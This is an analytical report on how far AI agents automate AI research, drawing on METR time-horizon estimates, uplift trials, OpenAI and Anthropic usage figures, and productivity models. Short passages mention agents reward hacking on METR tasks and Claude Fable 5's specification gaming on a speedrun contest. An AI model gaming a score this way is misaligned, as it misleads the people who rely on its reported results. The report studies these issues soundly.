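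METR needed harder tasks because models could already do most of the old ones. The estimates for earlier models, most of them from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), became much less certain as they rose:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
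| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The interval Cotra reported for Claude Opus 4.6 has an upper end more than twelve times its lower end. The figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are probably a little too high, because METR calculated them before it corrected its curve-fitting fault. That correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its old tasks.

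New tasks solve that problem but make it harder to compare models over time. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% for the same model, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The November figures are also not quite consistent. Doubling every 3.6 months for twenty months would turn 1 hour into about 47 hours, while growth from 1 hour to 27 implies doubling every 4.2 months. Either is much faster than the doubling every seven months that METR estimated for 2019 to 2025.

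### What a 27-hour horizon leaves out

METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long, since √(2 × 8) = 4. METR leaves out the times of people who failed, so hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler estimated that including the failures would raise models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

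METR gives an agent six attempts at each task and checks them for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the score without doing the work. Several people review the suspicious attempts. METR doesn't count many small jobs as one long task. If an agent solves a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, METR counts them as a thousand one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could have split the work between them.

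Passing an automatic test is also easier than producing work that somebody can use. In follow-up research, METR found that agents did substantially worse when graders judged the whole result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

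The 50% success rate matters most for long projects. If a project has ten steps and each depends on the success of the one before, an agent that succeeds at each step half the time finishes the project about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it finishes 11% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 90% of the time. An agent can retry a step if it notices the failure, so its real chances depend heavily on how well it judges its own work. Leike's 2023 idea of combining small, self-contained tasks into larger ones therefore needs far more reliability than a 50% horizon measures. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, which would have to be very short.

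### Agents and people on the same research problems

METR's time horizons come partly from RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk and colleagues at METR gave the test's seven problems to agents and to 61 human experts. One problem was to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model (training it further on a particular task) without changing what the script did. Another was to predict the best settings for a large training run from experiments with small ones. Each problem had a starting solution that scored 0 and a good reference solution that scored 1.

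With two hours each, the best agents of late 2024 scored about four times as high as the people. With eight hours, the people were slightly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours each over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents tried ideas much faster but gained less from extra time. People have since lost most of their advantage over longer periods on such problems. Kinniment and colleagues found that the models of November 2026 usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

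*PaperBench* (2025), another early comparison, used tasks closer to an intern's job. Starace and colleagues at OpenAI asked agents to reproduce 20 recent machine learning papers without using the original code. They split the work into 8,316 small items so that an agent could earn partial credit, and the best agent scored 21%. On three of the papers, people who had or were working towards doctorates in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours, while the best agent scored 27%.

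Newer tests give agents much more time. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed quality as efficiently as possible. The AI company Prime Intellect ran 18 models on a version of the contest that concerns the optimiser, the part of a training program that adjusts the model's internal numbers. The 153 runs had no human help and used eight H200 chips each. Some lasted eight days, which amounts to 1,536 chip-hours per run. OpenAI's own nanoGPT test of its GPT-5.6 Sol model used one chip for less than a day, so the longest Prime Intellect runs had at least 60 times as many chip-hours.

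Prime Intellect doubted that methods from such a contest would carry over to training real models. It valued the contest mainly because an agent learns quickly whether a change helped and can keep building on small improvements. Real research often lacks such quick feedback, especially when testing an idea requires an expensive training run.

Agents can also cheat to raise an automatic score. The forum post *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* compares three models on a similar contest, in which an agent must shorten the time one chip needs to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy. ("SOTA" is short for state of the art.) Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, did best and was also the most prone to specification gaming, which means meeting a task's literal requirements without achieving its purpose. A lab using such an agent would have to check how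 it achieved each improvement.

On these tests, agents perform like an intern who needs very little direction. The tests provide little evidence about the third rung, the automated AI researcher, which would have to decide for itself what was worth improving. In these tests, people have already chosen the problem and a single number to measure success.

### Do researchers work faster with AI?

A model can do well on tests without making experts faster. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial of uplift, meaning how much faster or better people work with AI than without it. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

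In the trial, tasks took the developers about 20% longer with AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%. The developers had far more knowledge of their projects than any model had, so this was a hard test for AI, and people on unfamiliar projects may have gained more. The trial is still a good reason to distrust researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

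METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data were unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. Those who gained the most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured gain too small.

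METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Some developers ran several agents at once, so METR could not tell how much time they spent on each task.

Another METR study, from February 2026, used 5,305 transcripts of people working with coding agents to estimate the productivity gain. METR treats the estimate as an upper bound because people tend to give agents the kinds of jobs that agents do well. People also give agents jobs they would never have done by hand, so some of the hours apparently saved would never have been spent.

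In its pilot of November 2026, METR avoided the problem of refusals by letting everyone use AI. As METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) explains, participants received either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 at random. They had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, much as in the RE-Bench problem. Those with Fable 5 reached the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours:

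speed-up = 8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8

The 1.8-fold gain from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 is large for two models that Anthropic released about four months apart. The gain over working without AI depends on how much Opus 4.6 helps. If Opus 4.6 makes people 1.5 times as fast as they would be alone, Fable 5 makes them about 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 gives no benefit on this task, Fable 5 makes them 1.8 times as fast.

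The figure also depends on comparing results at the eight-hour mark. Programmers usually find the biggest savings in a slow script early. If the Opus 4.6 group had improved its scripts very little after the fifth hour, even a slightly better model would have matched its final result hours sooner. The pilot covers a single task that a program can score, and METR published it as a research note, with less review than its full reports.

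METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) separately estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. That estimate covers the whole company's output and does not confirm the similar number from the pilot. The people in the pilot still directed the work and judged the results, so their agents were at most interns, however much time they saved.

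### Mathematics from a single prompt

AI has gone furthest on its own in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly one problem in eleven.

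That success rate would be poor for an employee, but it matters much less for a model that can try thousands of problems. Checking the results is the bigger problem. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. Specialists still had to read the other 400 or so. Even after a computer checks a proof, a person has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

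One of the most important results concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, because each of the n² entries in the answer needs about n multiplications. Over several decades, mathematicians found methods that lowered the exponent to about 2.37. Many expected the best possible exponent to be 2.

OpenAI's models proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, or 2.25, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026). In October, OpenAI published a method that reaches this exponent, and outside researchers have since proved the result again. In November, it published a proof that no method can do better, a different kind of achievement because it must rule out methods nobody has thought of. OpenAI also formalized the exponent in Lean, a language in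 which a computer checks every step of a proof.

For matrices with 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion. The actual reduction in work at that size could be much smaller or nonexistent, because the exponent only describes how the work grows for very large matrices. Earlier methods with low exponents had so much overhead that nobody used them in practice.

This kind of work is above the intern's rung. A mathematician who gets a finished proof from one prompt only sets the aim and decides what to do with the result, which is all that people do on the third rung. But the mathematician's aim is an exact statement, so it is clear what counts as an answer. An automated AI researcher has to turn a broad aim, such as making models more reliable, into equally exact questions.

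### Calculations and arguments in physics

AI is nearly as strong at calculations in theoretical physics. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues wrote 50 unpublished research problems with verifiable answers. A world expert in the right specialty could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but experts in neighbouring specialties would need much longer. The agents could search the literature and write programs, but they got no hints. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50, at an average cost of less than $3 a problem.

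The problems were new, so the model could not have memorised the answers. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a problem about a one-dimensional quantum system, in which the agent had to construct an energy function with two adjustable parameters and describe what happens at a special point. The physicists first marked several of the model's answers wrong, but those answers were right, and the model had found errors in the physicists' own solutions. Because there were only 50 problems, the model's true success rate on similar problems could still be as low as about 89%.

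A correct final answer doesn't show that every step towards it was sound. *PHYRD* (2026) is a harder test of those steps, because models have to reproduce arguments from physics research. When an assumption is changed, they also have to recognise which parts no longer hold and rework the argument. The models completed many of the individual derivations, but calculation errors and missing arguments prevented complete solutions.

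Chandra and colleagues also discussed why agents that calculate so well had not yet led a breakthrough in theoretical physics. Their test points to one possible reason, since the physicists had already done the work of finding 50 questions that were worth asking and possible to answer. The problems were about as hard as those an intern might be given, but the agents worked more independently than an intern would, since nobody helped them between the question and the answer.

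Nathaniel Craig, a particle physicist and visiting scientist at OpenAI, worked with GPT-6 Astra on a much larger problem. The Standard Model is physicists' theory of the known particles, but they lack a complete definition of it that holds when the forces between particles are strong. They can define simpler theories by replacing space and time with a grid of points. But on a grid, each left-handed particle tends to come with an unwanted right-handed partner, and the weak force acts differently on the two. A method from the 1990s removes the partners, but part of the problem remained open for more than 25 years.

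Craig had a strategy for the missing part but could not prove that it worked in every case. Astra took the lead on the detailed proof, according to Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026). The result is a candidate definition that other physicists still have to examine. Craig chose the question and the approach, and Astra did work that a capable collaborator might have done. Its role was therefore an intern's, although few interns could have written the proof.

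### Why problems with checkable answers came first

When answers can be checked automatically, a lab can use reinforcement learning to reward a model for right answers without anyone reading them. The lab can then run millions of attempts in training, far more than people could judge.

In use, it turns a low success rate into a high one. If a model finds a correct proof in a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

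1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof. A proof checker can easily find it. Without a checker, a mathematician would have to read up to 300 plausible manuscripts, most of them wrong, and might do better to work on the problem alone.

Recent trends fit this explanation. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that show faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. But checkable answers don't seem to be enough. Epoch found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine learning code for unusual problems without external tools, even though a program can score the results. Labs have not focused their recent training on that setting. Epoch also had only about a year of older data for this test, so it could have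 missed a speed-up.

Agents are weaker at tasks that depend on judgment. In METR's November report, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff also found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, yet Newsroom America adds that METR called the designs from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but the second suggests that judgment is improving too, from a lower starting point.

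METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain hard to establish. Researchers have to score the work by hand, which limits how much they can test, and they may disagree about how good it is. METR (2026) had ten working days to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and used only five tasks, including a low-budget version of the nanoGPT speedrun and a set of arguments for the model to rate.

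Some results in AI research are much easier to check than others. A program can measure the speed of a training script in minutes, so agents can practise making scripts faster and researchers can easily confirm the improvement. It may take months to learn whether a new research direction was worth pursuing, and even then researchers may not know whether another would have been better.

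## How much of the labs' own research do agents do?

By the autumn of 2026, agents were writing nearly all of Anthropic's new code, and at OpenAI they ran for more hours than the researchers worked. Both companies have published figures on this, but Google DeepMind does not seem to have published comparable ones. Unlike tests, these figures cover jobs that researchers hand over when they need the result. But research has sped up far less than agent activity has grown. The best outside estimate is that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled.

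### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, "according to our measurements", it had reached its goal of having an automated research intern by that month. It used "intern" to mean a system that does clearly specified research jobs while people direct it, "including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days".

When Altman and Pachocki set the goal in October 2025, they described an intern that would "meaningfully accelerate" OpenAI's researchers. The September definition covers only what the system can do. As for its effect on research, OpenAI said only that its data were consistent with many staff members' impression that agents were meaningfully speeding up the work.

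Most of the evidence concerns how much researchers use agents. At the start of 2026, the median researcher used them modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference (the computing needed to run a model) per day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday.

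eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that OpenAI's agents run for 24.8 hours per human research day. This count includes subagents, which other agents start. If one agent starts five others and all six spend an hour on the same bug, the total rises by six hours. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that runtime doesn't measure discoveries or successful experiments. An agent that runs all night without making progress adds more hours than one that finishes in ten minutes.

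OpenAI also reported that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, in data going back to January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But OpenAI's supply of chips also grew a lot over the same period, and more chips allow more experiments with or without agents.

The evidence from OpenAI's help desks is more persuasive, though it is partly anecdotal. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also fell, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had picked up the questions. Agents had evidently taken over work that people used to do for one another, and that a good research assistant would do.

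### Does the evidence extend to "a few days"?

OpenAI had an AI classifier read records of agents' work, judge whether they had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and estimate how long a person would have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. Success rates generally rose between January and July. When OpenAI discussed results by task length, the longest tasks were ones that would take a person four to eight hours. Someone had intervened at least once in over half of the successes at that length.

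The system can still qualify despite the interventions, since the definition allows for human direction, and human interns need help too. The length of the tasks is a bigger problem, because OpenAI gave no success rate for work of two or three days. Its figures therefore don't show how often an agent completes such a task or how much help it needs. The word "including" also makes the definition easy to meet, because a handful of successes would be enough.

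Other evidence, including METR's horizon of up to 27 hours for public models, makes it likely that there were such successes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

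OpenAI set the goal of building an AI intern, defined the term, built the classifier and announced the result, all without publishing a pass mark beforehand. An outside examiner might, for example, have chosen fifty three-day tasks that no agent had seen and required success on half. OpenAI also counted everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so some of the "researcher tasks" in its data were probably ordinary engineering. Its claim to have an intern is plausible, but it has not demonstrated it.

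### The jagged frontier

OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on 18 November. It was more specific about success, and less flattering. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the estimated share of delegated tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
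|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are much lower than METR's results would suggest. A model with a 27-hour horizon should complete about 70% of six-hour tasks if its success rate falls with task length as Claude Opus 4.6's does. Real research tasks are messier than METR's, which probably explains part of the difference. Researchers may also step in because they see a quicker way, even when the agent would eventually have succeeded.

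Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. Monitoring a training run is useful but tedious work that an agent can do at any hour. Inference code is harder to get right because it has to stay correct while using the chips as fully as possible.

Differences this large make the rising averages hard to interpret, because OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed. Suppose researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work, and checks on training runs rose from 10% to 50% of that work. The overall success rate would rise from 30% to 52% even if the agents had not improved. OpenAI's mix surely changed less than that, and independent tests show that models did get better between March and October. But some of the increase must come from researchers learning what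 to delegate. That helps the lab, but it is little evidence of whether agents can do the remaining work.

Use grew even faster than success. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of inference a day, four times the August figure, and Udinmwen reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. Average runtime rose to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, less than double the August figure. Spending and runtime grew at different rates over the same couple of months, which is a reason to be careful about treating either as a measure of research.

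The researchers themselves were of two minds. In interviews they criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made work that somebody else has to sort out. But in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, and the lost colleagues would be gone for the same three months, this values the agents at about

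1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7

times the output per person. METR's first trial with programmers is a warning about such answers, since those developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Nobody at OpenAI had to give up any colleagues to answer the question, either.

### What "led by Claude" means

According to Anthropic, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's shared codebase before February 2025, and over 80% by May 2026. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic put the September share at over 90%, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

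The share of code that agents write is a poor guide to the share of research they do. A rise from 80% to 90% halves the share that people write, but the tenth they still write may be the hardest part. The percentage also doesn't account for who decided what the code should do. If an engineer specified every function and had Claude write the code, Claude's share would be close to 100%.

Anthropic tried to measure research more directly in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Its best-known result is that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, describes the method in some detail in its summary, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

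Anthropic borrowed a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the levels for self-driving cars. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, through levels where AI assists or collaborates, to AL4, where it leads, and AL5, where it works with no human involvement. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad instruction while people only supervise. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them under 542 headings, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. The final index weights tasks by human working time.

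By this method, Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. By August, it was leading tasks under supervision in 26% of Anthropic's research and development, which corresponds roughly to the intern level on the four-level scale. This does not mean that Claude was running a quarter of the research programme.

The jump from under 1% in six months is probably real, but the cut-off makes it look steeper. If Claude did 45% of a task in February and 55% in August, the task would go from not led to led, even though Claude's contribution grew only modestly. If many tasks were near the cut-off in spring, a small improvement could have moved a lot of them across it.

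Using Claude as the judge is a weakness too. It may underestimate what people contributed in conversations at somebody's desk, which leave no record to sample. Someone who thinks hard about a problem and then types one sentence would look, in the records, like someone who gave a broad instruction. Both errors would make the AI's share too high. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems so they can monitor these figures.

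### Ten researchers, thirty-one agents

A hypothetical example shows how research could be going only slightly faster, even though OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays may seem to imply that it now goes three or four times as fast.

The ten people on a team each work 40 hours a week. Before they had agents, each experiment took one person 40 hours: 4 to choose and plan it, 28 to write and debug the code, and 8 to interpret the result. The team ran ten experiments a week and had enough chips for 15.

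With 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, the team has 1,240 agent-hours a week. Agents do all the coding, which takes them the same 28 hours per experiment as it took people. People still spend 12 hours choosing each experiment and interpreting its results, plus another 4 checking the agents' code.

| Resource | Calculation | Experiments it allows per week |
|---|---|---|
| Agent time | 1,240 / 28 | 44 |
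| Human time | 400 / 16 | 25 |
| Chips | Fixed supply | 15 |

The team can run 15 experiments, an increase of 50%. It would still run 15 if it used agents as heavily as OpenAI did in October (5.7 agent-workdays). Doubling the number of chips would raise the total to 25. To go higher, the team would need more people or less checking.

Running fifteen experiments instead of ten may not bring 50% more progress, either, because the team presumably tried its ten best ideas first. If each extra experiment is half as likely to lead to an improvement, the five extra ones add as much as two and a half of the original ten, and progress rises by 25%. Better ideas would help the team more than additional coding capacity would.

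Real limits are less rigid, since a team short of chips can try ideas on smaller models or have agents analyse old results more thoroughly. But OpenAI expects the same general pattern, with the tasks hardest to automate taking up more and more of researchers' effort and becoming the bottlenecks. It also says compute may become a more important limit over time. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) argues that, in science generally, faster work on some tasks may do little for discovery if other essential tasks stay slow.

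#### Checking

Anthropic expects human review to slow AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. It has already given part of this review to an automated Claude reviewer, which reads each proposed change. When Anthropic tested the tool on old code, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. The engineers who wrote the code had missed all of those bugs.

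People see very little of what the agents do. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and roughly 50 of them reach a human reviewer. This monitoring is meant to catch dangerous behaviour rather than bad research, but if research results were filtered as heavily, people would be trusting AI to decide which findings deserved their attention.

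#### Choosing a direction

OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. The amount of text grew in every phase between January and August, notably for technical help and for monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the text.

Text volume understates the importance of planning. A one-page plan can determine what 10,000 lines of code are for, so an agent could greatly influence the direction of research even if almost none of its text is plans. The interviews in the November report are more informative about this influence. Researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights for the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. One researcher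 had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas, according to The Rundown AI.

Scientists outside the labs already ask AI what to investigate. Liao and colleagues studied the ChatGPT messages of 1,819 academic scientists and found that they often do this when exploring a field. When they develop a particular research question, they usually bring the idea themselves and have the AI refine or evaluate it.

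Anthropic ran a small test of models' research judgment. It collected 129 moments from January to March 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude, took a wrong turn in an open-ended investigation. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, given the outcome of the session, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, made the better suggestion 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did so 64% of the time.

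A score of 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic selected moments when the human had gone wrong, and even a mediocre adviser should often beat a known mistake. The increase between models is better evidence, because all of them faced the same moments. But the test covers only the next step in an investigation, and choosing which investigation to start is a larger decision with much slower feedback.

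### What is eight times as much code worth?

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how large the gain could be, though some colleagues disagree with the analysis.

Let q be the amount of code a researcher produces and r the amount of everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. If β is the share of time that went on coding before AI, a standard formula from economics gives research output as

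Y = q^β × r^(1−β)

Kwa assumes that β was one half and that AI helps only with code. Multiplying q by 8 then multiplies output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

Kwa gets a factor of between about 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would have produced eight times as much of it only if coding had become extremely fast, and they would have spent the hours they saved on the other work. If code is a good substitute, they would have shifted their time towards coding, and a modest speed-up per hour would explain the eightfold rise.

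The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. In METR's first trial, ten developers who had tasks both with and without AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines with it. If Claude writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same work, which is the middle estimate, Anthropic's real increase in code is about 4.4-fold, and the formula gives 2.1. Researchers also ask agents for programs they would never have written by hand. At METR, people had agents diagram all the dependencies between a project's tasks, or redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Kwa's central estimate after these considerations was about 2.5.

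That factor applies to the researchers. Progress also depends on chips, and Kwa uses a rule that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had suggested:

progress = (speed of the staff)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

With compute held constant, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make progress only about 1.8 times as fast. The same relationship gives a rough ceiling for OpenAI's August figure. If an agent-workday were worth as much as a human one, 3.1 agent-workdays for each human one would mean 4.1 times as much labour and 2.2 times the progress. The true figure would be lower, because many agents working in parallel can't replace a few people thinking faster.

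By the third quarter, Anthropic's engineers were contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to the company's filing. By Kwa's two formulas, that would make researchers 6.7 times as productive and progress 2.8 times as fast. It seems more likely that lines of code have become a much less meaningful measure of productivity. The count had grown more than fivefold in a single quarter, whereas METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic's progress had only about doubled in speed.

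### How much faster must the staff be?

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. In May METR (2026) reported serious problems with a different staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and thought the results provided little evidence about the level of risk.

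Even people who accept a figure for staff productivity disagree about its effect on progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares estimates of the productivity gain needed to double overall progress. Anthropic had estimated about 40-fold, roughly ten times the gain it observed. The essay's own guess was about 5-fold, and it put the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model at around 8-fold. The last column below assumes that progress rises as a fixed power of staff speed, as in Greenblatt's rule.

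| Estimate | Staff speed-up needed to double progress | Progress if staff are 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa, using Greenblatt's rule | 3.5 times | 2.1 times |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 1.8 times |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8 times | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic | 40 times | 1.3 times |

The range from 1.3 to 2.1 comes entirely from different views of the bottlenecks. Anthropic's estimate is hard to defend because it implies that making a lab's staff 40 times as fast, with the same chips, would only double its output. Such a staff could design every experiment far more carefully and waste far less computing power.

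### From "well short" of double to about double

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was "well short" of doubling the speed of the company's progress and helped mostly with engineering rather than research judgment. In its risk report four months later, it said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported, it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast.

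The private version was less definite. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but admitted that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR read this version and calculated from one of its indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

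METR's own assessment measures improvement in the finished models, so it doesn't have to convert activity into progress. It found that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models.

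METR spent 11 weeks on the work, interviewed about 15 employees and looked at data on staffing and computing power. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for a rise to about 1.7. Kwa's method gives a similar figure for the spring, using entirely different data.

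Benchmarks mainly cover well-defined tasks, and labs have recently concentrated their training on tasks with checkable answers. Models could therefore have improved twice as fast on benchmarks but less than twice as fast on everything else. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. The ten-person team in the example would have hit a bottleneck immediately, so Anthropic has either had enough chips and reviewers so far or found ways to work with too few.

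Outsiders can check little of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research by then, a month before Anthropic told the public that its work was not yet going twice as fast.

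## Did research agents come about in the way the leaders expected?

In 2023 Leike and Amodei had expectations about how research agents would be trained, as well as when they would arrive. Leike wanted to break research into small tasks that people could rate one at a time. Amodei expected reinforcement learning to teach models longer tasks with little extra computing power. Since late 2024 developers have mostly trained their agents by rewarding final results, keeping only parts of Leike's method. They have also used far more computing power for reinforcement learning than Amodei expected.

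### Two ways to teach the same job

If a training run goes well for three days and then the model's error rises sharply and stays high, somebody has to find out why.

In Leike's approach, a fixed program divides the job into small tasks. It prompts the model to identify what changed in the logs before the failure, list possible causes, design an experiment to test the most likely one, write the code for it, and interpret the result. If the suspected cause is harmless, the program returns to the list. During training, people rate each answer separately, for example by judging whether this was a sensible cause to test first, without waiting to see whether anyone fixes the run. Leike told Filan that long-run goals were "not needed at all", because the model would only have to do well over the next few thousand tokens.

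With outcome training, the developer gives an agent the broken run and a computer, and tells it to get the run working. The agent chooses its own steps and nobody rates them. When it stops, perhaps 200 commands later, a program restarts the run and checks whether the error stays low. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, defines the two kinds of reward roughly like this:

outcome reward = 1 if the checker accepts the final result, and 0 otherwise

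process reward = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Here r₁ is the score for the first step and r_T the score for the last.

One attempt with a single pass or fail at the end teaches the model very little, so developers have it try the same problem many times and compare the attempts. In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek used, an attempt with reward r gets the weight

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

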